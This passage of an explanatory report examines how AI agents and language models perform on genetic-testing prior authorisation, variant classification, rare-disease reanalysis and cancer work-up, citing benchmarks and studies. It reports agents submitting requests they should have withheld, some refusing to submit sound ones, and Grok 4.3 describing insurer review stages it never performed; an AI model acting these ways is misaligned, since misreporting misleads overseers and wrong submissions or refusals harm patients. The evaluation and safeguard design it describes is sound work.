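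A vendor might show a clinic buying such a system a written analysis in which the model points out that the sample date is before the child's birth. This is good evidence that the model can detect the error, but very weak evidence of whether the agent will leave the form unsent. To find that out, the clinic needs a log of what the agent did with deficient requests.

Arora and Liu also gave the original prompt to a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a harder set of 180 cases that had 23 kinds of problem instead of five. This model made the opposite mistake, submitting only 6 requests and wrongly withholding 38 of the 39 sound ones. Both the model and the cases differed from those in the first study, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered. Arora and Liu suspect that AI companies change their models without announcing it, which may be true.

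They then had a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.8, improve the system by revising its prompt, harness and choice of model. They gave the agent 20 practice cases to learn from and ran the procedure three times on those same cases. The counts of deficient requests below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Sound requests submitted (of 39) | Deficient requests stopped for the right reason (of 141) |
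|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, original set-up | 1 | 90 |
| Revised agent, first run | 18 | 91 |
| Revised agent, second run | 37 | 105 |
| Revised agent, third run | 2 | 56 |

The second run produced a much better agent than the other two, but only 10 of its 37 forms for sound requests were entirely correct. A clinic could not have predicted from the procedure which of the three agents it would get.

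### The same failure in two broader benchmarks

Two other research groups have tested agents on a wider range of administrative work. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford project, simulates a record system, two payer portals and a fax system, drawing on more than 100 hours of watching staff do the work. It contains 135 tasks, 60 of them on prior authorisation, divided into 1,698 checks. An agent passes a task only if it meets all of its checks.

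The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 using Anthropic's computer-use software, passed 36.3% of all tasks and 38.3% of the prior authorisation tasks. It met 78.4% of the individual checks. The average task has 12 or 13 checks, so an agent can meet most of them and still fail the task.

In one task, the agent must process an order for a feeding pump. The insurer requires a face-to-face evaluation from the past six months, but the one on file is about ten months old. The agent should not send a fax. It should keep the order on the worklist and write a note explaining the hold. Handler reports that many systems can read the date but proceed anyway, and some try to submit or fax the incomplete documents.

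It is hard to say how common this is because Bedi and colleagues break down their results by type of work, not by whether the agent should have stopped. The feeding pump task was one of the equipment orders, the best agent's strongest category, where it succeeded on 73.3% of 15 tasks.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for each correct outcome. The benchmark, led by the company Actava AI, has 75 tasks in 20 simulated healthcare applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents for the agent to consult. The researchers tested 30 combinations of model and harness three times on each task. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 28.0%.

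In 25 of the tasks, the agent took the clinic's role and prepared a prior authorisation request. The 30 combinations passed an average of 37.8% of attempts on the eight tasks where the agent should have submitted the request, 1.6% on the 12 where documents were missing, and 2.2% on the five where the patient's record lacked the evidence that the insurer required.

To pass when a request was incomplete, an agent had to hold the request, work out what was missing and ask the clinician for it. Some agents ran out of time or gave up, so these low figures do not mean that agents wrongly submitted 98% of the incomplete requests. Still, the results were similar when the agent played the insurer's nurse reviewer. It passed 22.2% of attempts when the right decision was to approve, 9.4% when it was to deny and 0.6% when it was to pause the case and ask for more information.

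A healthcare worker who had not helped create the prior authorisation tasks tried five of them and passed them all, including three where something was missing. The tasks were therefore at least possible, but one person and five tasks are too few for a proper comparison with the agents.

Some agents in the benchmark also stopped too early. In a request for shoulder surgery, Grok 4.3 found all the information it needed but left the form blank and recommended next steps instead of taking them. GPT-5.5 sometimes kept checking the handbook and refused to submit when it was uncertain. In another case, Grok 4.3 used no tools but described taking an insurer's review of cataract surgery through the nurse's and doctor's stages, so anyone who read only its account would have thought most of the work was done.

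### Keeping the final step out of the agent's hands

The simplest protection is a completeness check in ordinary code, which can easily compare two dates or detect an empty field. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* describes such a system for radiotherapy requests. It uses fixed rules and no AI to collect the details that insurers commonly ask for and flag missing ones for staff to enter. When an agent submits the request, the software has to run the check automatically and block submission until it passes. If the agent can decide whether to run the check or how to act on the result, it may submit an incomplete request.

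Code will not catch every deficient case. Of the 141 that Arora and Liu used, 53 had faults in the record's fields, such as a missing laboratory number or a malformed membership number, and rules could probably find most of these. The other 88 required somebody to understand the clinical note, which might, for example, describe a condition with no sign of an inherited cause or show that the child already has a genetic diagnosis.

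A model can help check requests, since Gemini 3 Pro was good at finding problems when it was not also working through the portal. A clinic could have one model fill in the form and a second model look for reasons not to send it, with ordinary software blocking the request if the second model finds any. Nie and colleagues recommend a similar modular system, with several agents under human supervision. The clinic would also have to measure false alarms, because a checker as cautious as Gemini 3.5 Flash would block nearly every sound request.

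A person should approve any step that the clinic cannot undo, such as submitting a request or faxing a patient's records. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, nobody can edit a submission once the agent has sent it. A real insurer may accept a correction, but it may already have acted on a false statement.

Silna Health, which runs agents on insurers' portals, hands a case to a person when the agent meets a problem it cannot solve with confidence. This helps when an agent gets stuck, but it would do little to prevent the failure in the *Hard to Halt* sandbox, where agents went ahead with requests they should have withheld. It would be safer to let the agent save drafts and give only staff the login that can submit them. Every request would then reach a person before submission, whether or not the agent had noticed a problem.

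The person approving a request also needs time to review it and information to check it against. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* notes that someone who clicks "approve" in under five seconds is technically in the loop but is not exercising oversight. Clinicians are also prone to automation bias, so the approval screen should show the relevant parts of the record beside the form, along with any problems the checks found. In one χ-Bench run, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro requested a hereditary cancer panel for a 45-year-old with breast cancer and affected relatives on her mother's side. Every required form passed the software's completeness check, but the letter explaining why she needed the test contained "has been480.00000000000006", an error that a person reading the letter would have noticed immediately.

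The clinic should not rely on the insurer to catch errors the clinic misses. According to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, about three in four health plans say they use AI to approve requests, so there may be no careful human reader at the insurer. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play both the clinic and the insurer in 23 tasks, the pass rate fell from 30.4% to zero, mostly because the insurer's agent never completed the doctor's decision.

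Before using an agent, a clinic should test it on deficient requests, where the correct outcome is to stop. If 5 requests in 100 are deficient, an agent that submits everything will handle 95% of requests correctly while missing every deficient one. The test also needs sound requests, because an agent that submits nothing will get every deficient case right. The clinic should report accuracy on deficient and sound requests separately.

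A clinic should test an agent more than once on the same cases, because its result on a given case can change between runs. Arora and Liu ran two of their revised agents three times each on the same 180 cases. The overall scores barely changed, but 19 cases for one agent and 24 for the other switched between success and failure. The clinic should also repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt or harness changes.

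### What simulated portals leave out

All these results come from simulated portals and invented patients, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The simulated work is probably easier than the real work, because Bedi and colleagues left out security codes, CAPTCHAs and session timeouts, and their portals never change, whereas real insurers redesign their pages and revise their policies. But a real portal may reject an incomplete form, and an experienced colleague may notice a strange request before it is sent.

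The mix of cases is also artificial. In the follow-up by Arora and Liu, 78% of the requests were deficient, presumably far more than a genetics clinic would see. The researchers also planted definite errors, each with a known right answer, so the simulation cannot show how an agent would handle ambiguous requests. In practice, a note may be vague about whether an earlier test covered the right gene, and two experienced counsellors could disagree about whether to submit the request.

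Agents are difficult to test on the real portals because, as Silna Health points out, nobody can send an insurer fake requests. A clinic could instead have the agent prepare real requests but stop before submitting them, while staff file requests as usual, then count how often the agent was ready to submit something that staff held back. This would be slow, because if staff hold back 1 request in 50, the clinic would need about 1,000 requests to see 20 that staff held back.

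## Interpreting variants and reopening unsolved cases

Once the insurer has agreed to pay, the laboratory sequences the sample and must interpret its variants. In Ruth's case, scientists need to classify one unusual *BRCA2* variant. For a child with an unexplained illness, they may have to find the variant that matters among thousands. If they can't find it, the case joins a backlog of unsolved cases that few people have time to reopen.

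Researchers have tried using language models to interpret variants and to reopen unsolved cases. The models often misread the evidence, but many of these mistakes are easier to catch than a mistake in an insurance form, because a scientist can look up most of the statements in the model's explanation.

### How evidence adds up to a class

The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published the 28 ACMG/AMP criteria in 2015. Each criterion has a code that shows whether the evidence suggests a variant is pathogenic or benign, and how strong that evidence usually is. PS3 stands for pathogenic, strong, number 3, and applies when a well-established experiment shows that the variant damages the gene's function. BS3 is the benign counterpart, for experiments that find no damage. PM2 (moderate) covers variants that are very rare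 in the general population, and PP3 (supporting) covers those that software predicts to be harmful.

The 2015 guideline listed the combinations of evidence that were enough to put a variant in each class. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants*, a study of a gene involved in lung cancer, gives two of them. A variant is classed as pathogenic if it has one strong, two moderate and two supporting pieces of evidence, and as likely pathogenic if it has two moderate and two supporting pieces. A later version of the guideline replaces the list with a points system.

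| Strength of evidence | Points | Multiplies the odds that the variant is harmful by |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 |

Evidence that the variant is harmless subtracts the same number of points. *Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria with pilot variant curation* classifies a variant as pathogenic at 10 points or more, likely pathogenic at 6 to 9, uncertain at 0 to 5, and likely benign or benign below zero. These thresholds come from an expert panel of ClinGen, a US government-funded programme that classifies variants and adapts the criteria to particular genes. The two combinations from 2015 total 10 and 6 points, the minimums for pathogenic and likely pathogenic.

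The odds in the table come from a talk by Laner (2026), and they explain why the points can simply be added. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08. The calculation usually starts from a 10% chance that the variant is harmful, which is odds of 1 to 9. After *n* points,

odds = (1/9) × 2.08ⁿ.

Six points give odds of about 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that the variant is harmful. Ten points give about 168 to 1, or 99.4%. Laner puts the cut-offs for the two classes at 90% and 99%.

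Suppose a language model drafts a classification of Ruth's variant, treating rarity as supporting evidence only, as several newer rule sets do.

| Claim in the draft | Criterion | Points | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variant is almost absent from the general population | PM2, supporting | 1 | A population database |
| Prediction software expects it to be harmful | PP3, supporting | 1 | The software's scores |
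| An experiment showed that it stops the protein working | PS3, strong | 4 | The cited paper |

The total is 6, so the variant is likely pathogenic. Ruth may consider having her ovaries removed, and her daughters may take the test. But if a scientist finds in the paper that the experiment tested a neighbouring variant, the total drops to 2. The variant is then of uncertain significance, with about a 32% chance of being harmful, and Ruth's oncologist should not change her care because of it.

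The citation can also be wrong in other ways. If the paper did test Ruth's variant, but with a method that justifies only supporting strength, the total is 3 and the variant is still uncertain. If a strong experiment found that the protein worked normally, the model has reversed the result. The total is then 2 − 4 = −2, and the variant is likely benign.

A new standard is being piloted but is not yet in use. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues describe draft version 4.0, which keeps the points, adds flow diagrams to guide the scientist, and splits the uncertain class into high, middle and low. ClinGen labels its pilot calculator a draft that is not for clinical use, and its *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) lists changes made as late as July to how the calculator works out points. The threshold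 for a benign classification may also change. The *RS1* panel requires −7 points, but the pilot counts −4 as benign.

The pilot also gives some idea of how far human experts agree when they have the same evidence. Scientists at clinical laboratories classified 30 variants, with an average of 26 classifications per variant. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of the scientists agreed on whether it was harmful, uncertain or harmless. But for one deletion with an expected score of 7 points, 16 scientists chose likely pathogenic and 10 chose uncertain. If a language model disagrees with an expert about a variant like that, it is not necessarily wrong.

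### Marking the criteria as well as the class

A model can reach the right class for the wrong reasons, for example by counting an experiment that nobody did and missing a real one of the same weight. In *VariantBench*, Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues (2025) therefore scored the models on each criterion as well as on the final class. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 variants that each change a single amino acid in a protein, with 20 variants from each of the five classes.

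The models received each variant's name, its frequency in the population and the scores from prediction software. They had to decide which of five criteria applied, choose a class and give a short reason for each decision. Besides PM2 and PP3, the criteria were BS1, BA1 and PS1. BS1 and BA1 count as evidence that a variant is benign when it is too common to cause a rare disease. PS1 applies when the variant changes the protein in exactly the same way as one that the ClinVar database already lists as pathogenic.

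Gemini chose the right class for about half the variants, GPT-4o for fewer, and Claude for 21%, which is roughly the score expected from guessing. All three were better at judging the individual criteria than at choosing the class. GPT-4o and Gemini had F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.93 on rarity, but only about 0.3 on BS1, which depends on a narrow range of frequencies.

On PS1, all three models scored close to zero when they relied on memory. The researchers then added ClinVar's answer, "yes" or "no", to the prompt. Gemini and GPT-4o rose to about 1.00, but Claude reached only 0.08. The scores from memory are more useful, because the second test only required the models to copy the answer. A laboratory should have ordinary software query the database and give the model the result.

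Claude's most common mistake was calling a variant uncertain. Even with the ClinVar line, it did this for about 95% of the likely pathogenic variants and 87.5% of the pathogenic ones. Such a mistake would leave a carrier without the screening she needed, though it would not lead to an unnecessary operation.

The answer key is inconsistent with the points system. The three criteria that count towards pathogenicity are together worth 7 points at their usual strengths, so no variant in the benchmark could be classified higher than likely pathogenic, but the key labels 20 of them pathogenic. GPT-4o lost marks for classifying about 80% of these 20 as likely pathogenic, the highest class the points allowed, while Gemini earned credit for classifying about 40% of them as pathogenic. The scores for individual criteria are therefore better evidence than the scores for the overall class.

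Basharat and colleagues also report that the reasons GPT-4o and Gemini gave were "faithful" more than 95% of the time, compared with about 42% for Claude. They measured this by checking whether each reason mentioned the relevant number, such as the variant's frequency. Mentioning the number helps a reviewer, who can compare it with the database. But as the researchers acknowledge, it is weak evidence that the model used the number to reach its answer, because a model can repeat a number without using it.

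### Reading the papers behind a criterion

Software can handle frequencies and prediction scores without a language model, but reviewing the literature is slow. Murugan, in *Accelerating Variant Interpretation with Large Reasoning Models*, a set of slides from Baylor College of Medicine, says a hard variant takes about 80 minutes. Murugan names PS3 and PS4 as criteria that need a human reader. PS4 depends on how many patients with the disease carry the variant.

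*CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tested eight models on this kind of reading, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini. It compared their answers with those of ClinGen's expert curators, who had read the same papers. In one test, with 205 examples, the model received a paper's full text, the variant, the disease and the expert panel's instructions, and had to choose the right code.

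The models were fairly good at judging whether the evidence supported a pathogenic or benign classification, and GPT-4o's precision on this was 0.86. The best precision on the exact code was only 0.42, from o4-mini, so more than half the codes it proposed did not match the curators'.

In another test, the researchers asked the models whether a paper met the requirements of a given code. The curators had answered yes in 43% of the 242 examples, but four of the eight models returned "yes" in about two thirds. GPT-4o had the best F1, 0.634, though a program that always returned "yes" would have scored about 0.61. GPT-4o also accepted 56% of the codes that the curators had rejected. In Ruth's case, wrongly accepting a code could add the 4 points that change a variant from uncertain to likely pathogenic.

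Queen and colleagues then looked at the explanations for codes that the models had chosen correctly. Only 49% of GPT-4o's explanations cited the same evidence as the curators' and drew the same conclusion from it. The figure rose to 70% when the prompt included 30 examples, though GPT-4o may have picked up the curators' style from them. Another language model judged whether the explanations matched, and it agreed only moderately well with a human reviewer. An explanation that differs from the curators' may still be valid. Even so, a correct code is not enough reason to skip reading the paper.

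The strength of the evidence is harder to judge than its direction. In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, Saadat and Fellay (2026) tested o4-mini and the older GPT-4o-mini on 466 pairs, each matching a variant with a paper that ClinGen's curators had cited. When o4-mini found the variant in the paper and reached a decision, it was right 96% of the time about whether the experiment showed damage. But both models chose the right strength, out of four levels, in only 34% to 36% of cases, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

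That matters because the strength of the evidence determines the points. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification*, a study of the heart gene *SCN5A*, grades experiments by how many standard deviations a variant's function falls below the reference level. A drop of four or more is strong evidence, worth 4 points; three to four is moderate, worth 2; and two to three is supporting, worth 1. In Ruth's case, only a strong result would make the variant likely pathogenic.

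A high overall score can also hide a serious weakness. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.96 on direction, but it misread 63% of the experiments that had found no damage. Those experiments were a small share of the total, so the errors hardly affected the score. A laboratory that relied on GPT-4o-mini would miss most of the evidence that a variant is harmless.

Sometimes a model cannot find the variant in the paper. In the study by Saadat and Fellay, this happened with 26% to 30% of the pairs, and the system then declined to decide, which is much safer than guessing. One reason models miss variants is that older papers number the parts of a protein differently. Murugan gives the example of a 1998 paper whose table lists the variant now called Asp482His as D461H. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised it and explained the numbering. Claude Sonnet 4 listed D461H among the names to look for, but then reported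 that the paper did not contain the variant in any form.

A reviewer who read only the conclusion would have believed it, but with the list of names, they could have searched the paper for D461H and found the mistake in a minute.

Newer models seem to be better at this work. Murugan reports that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with experts about 85% to 90% of the time on case evidence from 281 papers. They were also about 98% accurate at detecting whether a paper contained the variant in question, which is less impressive because all but 13 of the papers did. In one paper, Gemini found 14 patients with a variant in *MUTYH*, a colorectal cancer gene, but correctly counted none of them because the rules for a recessive disease excluded them all. Common errors included counting relatives as separate cases and counting patients already described in an earlier paper.

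Newer models can still overrate the evidence. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 frequently did so outside genetics. When asked whether an operation helped people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though its response mentioned that nobody had run a randomised trial.

Some developers limit the damage from model errors by letting the model extract evidence but not choose a variant's class. *OtoVCE* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses fixed rules to classify variants in genes for hereditary hearing loss. It uses DeepSeek-V3 only for variants that remain uncertain. The model reads the literature, grades the evidence and cites its sources, and the rules then convert the grades into a class. The software also checks that every cited paper exists, and all 3,185 citations passed.

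That check would catch an invented paper but not a misdescribed one. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a test of GPT-5 on an orthopaedic exam, found that a third of the model's references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some cited for correct answers. Overrating a single paper can be enough to change a variant's class. Ye and colleagues found that 211 of 2,389 uncertain variants were one supporting point short of likely pathogenic.

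### Reopening 376 unsolved cases

About half of people with a suspected rare disease still have no diagnosis after extensive testing, and some of the answers may be in data that laboratories already hold. Researchers keep linking new genes to diseases, so a variant with no known link to disease in 2016 may be an obvious cause today. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a review of 29 studies in which reanalyzing the data, typically after about two years, produced a diagnosis for 10% of patients.

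The best-documented attempt to reanalyze unsolved cases with a language model comes from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI. Jaech and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in June 2026 as *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield*. They used o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the literature and reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI has since released newer models.

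In OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), the team removed identifying details from each case and gave the model the patient's age and gender, standard terms for the symptoms and sometimes a clinician's notes. The model also received a table of variants listing each one's rarity, predicted effect on the protein, ClinVar classification and the quality of the sequencing signal in each family member. Most cases included both parents, which helps to show whether a variant is new in the child.

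People and conventional software had narrowed the search before the model was used. In OpenAI's discussion *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), the geneticist Alan Beggs, who co-wrote the study, explains that a patient's file may begin with about 500,000 variants. After analysts remove the common ones, up to 10,000 remain, in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes. The model usually reduced these to two to six candidates, though Beggs says that sometimes none of them is right.

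The prompt required an explanation first, not just a ranked list of genes. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic cause and connect the symptoms, inheritance pattern, variant and literature in an argument that a reviewer could question.

The team developed this prompt on cases they had already solved, adding warnings as they noticed patterns in the mistakes. For example, they warned the model not to trust variants that the sequencing machine had read only a few times. In a varied set of 51 solved cases, the model then found the correct gene and variant in each of two runs for 48 (94%). In 57 neuromuscular cases, it did so for 45 (79%). In another 15 cases with long-read sequencing, which reads DNA in longer pieces, it named the right gene every time and both harmful copies in 12.

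These results probably overstate the model's performance, since the team used the solved cases to improve the prompt. Some answers may also have been easy to spot, because the table included ClinVar classifications, and a variant that explains a solved case may already be marked as pathogenic there.

In an early set of 20, the model seemed to get one solved case wrong. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) quotes Catherine Brownstein, who leads gene discovery at the hospital's Manton Center, as saying "we were wrong" after the team looked at the case again. The patient had two relevant variants, and the experts had considered only one. A simple comparison with the reference standard would have counted the better answer as an error.

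The team then ran the model on 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve. The table gives the number of confirmed diagnoses, with 95% confidence intervals for the yield.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% (4.9–17.6%) |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% (1.8–16.0%) |
| Sudden unexpected death in children | 200 | 2 | 1.0% (0.1–3.6%) |
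| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% (1.7–40.5%) |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% (2.9–7.5%) |

The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of cases. More than half were sudden deaths, many of which may not have a single genetic cause. Without the sudden deaths, the yield would be 16 in 176, or 9.1%.

A woman named Kyra received one of the 18 diagnoses. Her muscles began to weaken when she was nine, and by 13 she was using a ventilator and a wheelchair. Shortly before her 28th birthday, a genetic counsellor called and told her she had a rare muscle disease caused by a variant in the gene *HSPB8*.

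Seven of the diagnoses were what the researchers call rediscoveries, meaning that someone elsewhere had already made the diagnosis but it was missing from the records the team reviewed. OpenAI counts these seven among the 18, although the abstract lists them separately as a secondary result. If OpenAI's count is right, 11 diagnoses were new, or 2.9% of the cases. The rediscoveries are still useful evidence because other experts had reached the same answers independently. They also suggest that a hospital could solve some of its cases just by keeping its records up to date.

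In several rediscoveries and other cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful, so much simpler software might have found it. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes a European project that searched 4,411 unsolved cases for variants already known to be harmful. It used fixed queries and no language model, and solved 120 cases, or 2.7%. The Boston study had different patients, so the two yields are not directly comparable. It did not report running a similar search on its own cases, so it is unclear how much the language model added.

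At least one diagnosis would have been hard to reach that way. A child with early psychosis also had heart, immune and developmental problems. No single variant in the variant table explained them all, but the table did contain a run of low-quality readings on chromosome 22. The model proposed that a piece of the chromosome, known as 22q11.2, was missing. This deletion causes DiGeorge syndrome, which can produce all these symptoms. Further genome sequencing confirmed the deletion.

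When a piece of one chromosome is missing, the sequencing machine has less DNA to read there, so poor readings can be a sign of a deletion as well as a source of error. The prompt's warning about unreliable readings could easily have led the model to ignore them. The study did not systematically test whether the model can find deletions, so despite this success, the number it missed is unknown.

### How a candidate became a diagnosis

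The team decided in advance what would count as a diagnosis, and a candidate had to pass several checks. At least two members reviewed each candidate and settled any disagreement by consensus. This would catch an obvious misreading of a paper or a gene that did not fit the symptoms. However, the reviewers read the same persuasive explanation and could see how confident the model was, so they could make the same mistake. Spichak quotes the researcher Aranzazu Viñas, who warns that AI errors may be especially hard to notice in rare diseases because the evidence is so limited.

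The experts also classified the variant under the ACMG/AMP criteria, and only pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants counted. This requires the reviewers to judge how strong each piece of evidence is, which the models in the benchmarks did badly. But a variant can be pathogenic without explaining the patient's illness. Beggs recalls sequencing a sick child and finding a variant, inherited from the mother, that raised the risk of breast cancer. It explained the cancers in the mother's family but was an incidental finding for the child.

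Next, a laboratory with the US certification required for reporting patients' results confirmed the finding. This step protects against sequencing errors and mixed-up samples, and it does not depend on the model's argument. The laboratory's test can rule out the diagnosis by showing that the variant is not in the patient's DNA, but it cannot prove that a variant it finds caused the illness.

Finally, the clinical team returned the result to the family. Clinicians who know the patient may notice that a symptom does not fit, or that a healthy relative has the same variant. They can also explain what remains uncertain, which matters if the variant is only likely pathogenic.

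These checks make the 18 diagnoses credible, even for readers who distrust the model or are wary of OpenAI's part in the study. But they cannot catch cases in which the model left the right variant off its list. Any such patient remained among the 358 without a diagnosis, some of whom may have had a cause that was already in the table.

### Confidence scores and false leads

The model also gave each answer a confidence score. In the solved cases, the mean of the lowest scores was 85.6 when the model was consistently correct and 42.1 when its answer was wrong or unknown. The gap is large enough to justify reviewing the high-scoring candidates first, as the team did.

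OpenAI says that the scores were not calibrated to match how often the model was correct, so a score of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right. The two averages also do not show how much the groups' scores overlap. A few wrong answers could have scored 95, and those would be most likely to mislead a reviewer.

The larger problem is that unsolved cases are less likely than solved ones to have a right answer to find. Suppose 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones score above 80. If the model is right in 850 of 1,000 solved cases, 765 correct answers and 15 wrong ones score above 80, so 98% of high-scoring answers are right. If it is right in only 50 of 1,000 unsolved cases, 45 correct answers and 95 wrong ones score above 80, so 32% of high-scoring answers are right. These numbers are invented, but the drop would occur with any imperfect score.

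The researchers did not report how many high-scoring candidates failed review, which would have shown how reliable a high score was in the unsolved cases. They also did not measure the false leads or the time reviewers spent on them. If the model proposed two to six candidates in each of the 376 cases, it proposed 752 to 2,256 in total, or 42 to 125 for every diagnosis. Experts may have dismissed most of these within minutes, especially those with low scores, but Brownstein says she has sometimes spent several hours on a variant before realising that it could not be the cause.

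This information would help a hospital decide whether to adopt the method. Reopening old cases is well worth it if each diagnosis takes a day of an expert's time, but if it takes two months, the expert might solve more cases by working on new patients. The European project at least reported that its queries returned an average of 1.45 variants per case, which another hospital could use to estimate the work involved.

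False leads are also likely to cause more trouble outside a specialist centre. A small hospital may not have two people who can recognise a bad candidate, so it may order extra tests or worry a family. Brownstein wants to build a tool that hospitals everywhere can use, and the OpenAI Foundation has given the Manton Center a grant to develop one. According to Spichak, the Boston team plans to measure false positives, clinicians' effort and any effect on care.

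### An explanation as a list of claims

The model's explanations were useful in Boston because the reviewers treated them as claims to check. A reviewer could check each part of the argument for the 22q11.2 deletion. The continuous run of poor readings on chromosome 22 was in the table, the child's heart and immune problems were in the record, and the link between those problems and the deletion was in the literature. A new genome sequence could then settle whether the child had the deletion.

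None of these checks required anyone to know how the model had reached its answer. It might have guessed DiGeorge syndrome from the symptoms and then searched for readings that fitted. Its explanation would not have described its actual reasoning, but sequencing would still have confirmed the deletion. Similarly, a scientist can correct the draft on Ruth's variant by opening the cited paper, regardless of how the model produced the citation.

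Checking each claim does not always establish the conclusion. In a patient with vitiligo, in which the skin loses pigment, the model proposed a small deletion in the gene *S1PR1* as the cause. Brownstein was sceptical until she saw that it had found a paper from about 2000 suggesting a link, and several others that together suggested a mechanism. The papers are real and the argument is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that the deletion causes vitiligo. The team is investigating it as a hypothesis and did not count it among the 18 diagnoses.

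A draft can also omit important evidence even when every claim in it is true. Suppose the paper in Ruth's draft does show that her variant damages the protein, but a later and equally strong study found that the protein works normally. The model cites only the first. A scientist who checks every line of the draft will find no mistake and report a likely pathogenic variant with 6 points, when the correct total is 2. Because the draft doesn't show that anything is missing, the scientist has to search for evidence against pathogenicity before signing the report.

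## Color Health's Cancer Copilot and the search for missing work-up

Ruth's oncologist has to check her record for missing tests. Patients often find out at their first oncology appointment that part of their work-up is missing, and then wait several more weeks for results. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which every four-week delay in cancer surgery raised the risk of death by 6% to 8%.

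Color Health, a US company that runs an online cancer clinic, built the Cancer Copilot with OpenAI's models to list the tests that a newly diagnosed patient still needs. A language model reads the patient's record, but ordinary software recommends the tests by applying rules taken from guidelines, which makes the Copilot's mistakes unusually easy to trace. Its accuracy is less certain than the company's publicity suggests, because the main study measured how often one physician changed the output rather than how often it was right.

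### From guideline to work-up list

Color first has to turn the guidelines into rules. *LLMs in healthcare* (Al-Dajani, 2026) lists NCCN, the US Preventive Services Task Force and UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, among the sources for breast cancer. Much of the logic in such documents is in flow charts stored as images. According to *Color Health*, OpenAI's 2024 account of the project, OpenAI and Color had GPT-4 Vision describe screenshots of the charts in words.

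OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, then extracts the possible recommendations, the questions each one depends on, and a logical rule that combines the answers. Experts review the rules before anyone uses them. Writing the guideline as formal logic also exposes contradictions and gaps that a reader might miss.

Each question covers a single fact. Al-Dajani (2026), in *Expertise is what we want*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, gives the example "Is the patient's age > 70?" One of the rules for genetic testing, in simplified form, is

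breast cancer = yes AND younger than 65 = yes → recommend a multigene panel.

When a patient arrives, GPT-4o reads the structured fields, clinic notes and PDF files in her record. It answers each question "yes", "no" or "unknown", writes a short reason, and cites sentences from the record. A clinician reviews these answers and corrects any that are wrong.

The software then runs the answers through the rules, which always give the same result for the same answers. It marks each recommended test as complete or incomplete, and a language model summarizes why the patient needs it. The clinician checks this second list too and can add, edit or remove items.

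Ruth's clinician would therefore see the question "Is the patient younger than 65?" before any recommendation that depends on it. If the answer is wrong, correcting it once corrects every recommendation that uses it. A clinic should also ask how the rules treat "unknown". If they treat it as "no", they could remove a test from the list because nobody recorded a fact, much as a blank age kept GARDE from flagging patients.

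Color keeps each guideline in a separate file with a version number. A hospital can stay on an old version until it has trained its staff, or check last year's care against last year's guideline. It can also rank the files. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for example, might rank its own rules first, ASCO's second and NCCN's third. When two files conflict, the software follows the higher-ranked one or shows the conflict to the clinician.

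The order matters for patients like the 58-year-old with no qualifying relative, because ASCO and NCCN give different advice on testing her. Al-Dajani and colleagues warn that a higher file could also accidentally override part of a lower rule. They suggest keeping each file narrow, for example by writing one for breast cancer instead of one for all cancers.

### What a physician changed in 100 cases

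Color and UCSF tested the Copilot on the records of 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer. The software processed each case twice, once with the records up to the date of diagnosis and once with all records up to the start of treatment. All the patients had already begun treatment, so the results did not affect their care. A primary care physician employed by Color reviewed the output of all 200 runs and changed whatever seemed wrong. The researchers later sorted the changes by cause.

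| | Answers about the patient | Work-up items |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 200 runs | 12,532 | 2,971 |
| Changed by the physician | 260 (2.1%) | 135 (4.5%) |
| Valid corrections | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Changes due to the study's de-identified data | 0.7% | none reported |
| Physician's own mistakes | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The average run contained about 63 answers, so an error rate of 1.3% means about 0.8 wrong answers per run. If the errors were spread randomly across runs, slightly more than half of the runs would contain at least one. But the errors probably cluster, because a model that miscalculates a patient's age may get several questions wrong at once.

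The published percentages imply 161 valid corrections to the answers. In 65 of them, the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from the record. For example, it answered that a patient was postmenopausal because she was over 50, but the record did not contain enough evidence to tell. Another 59 involved dates.

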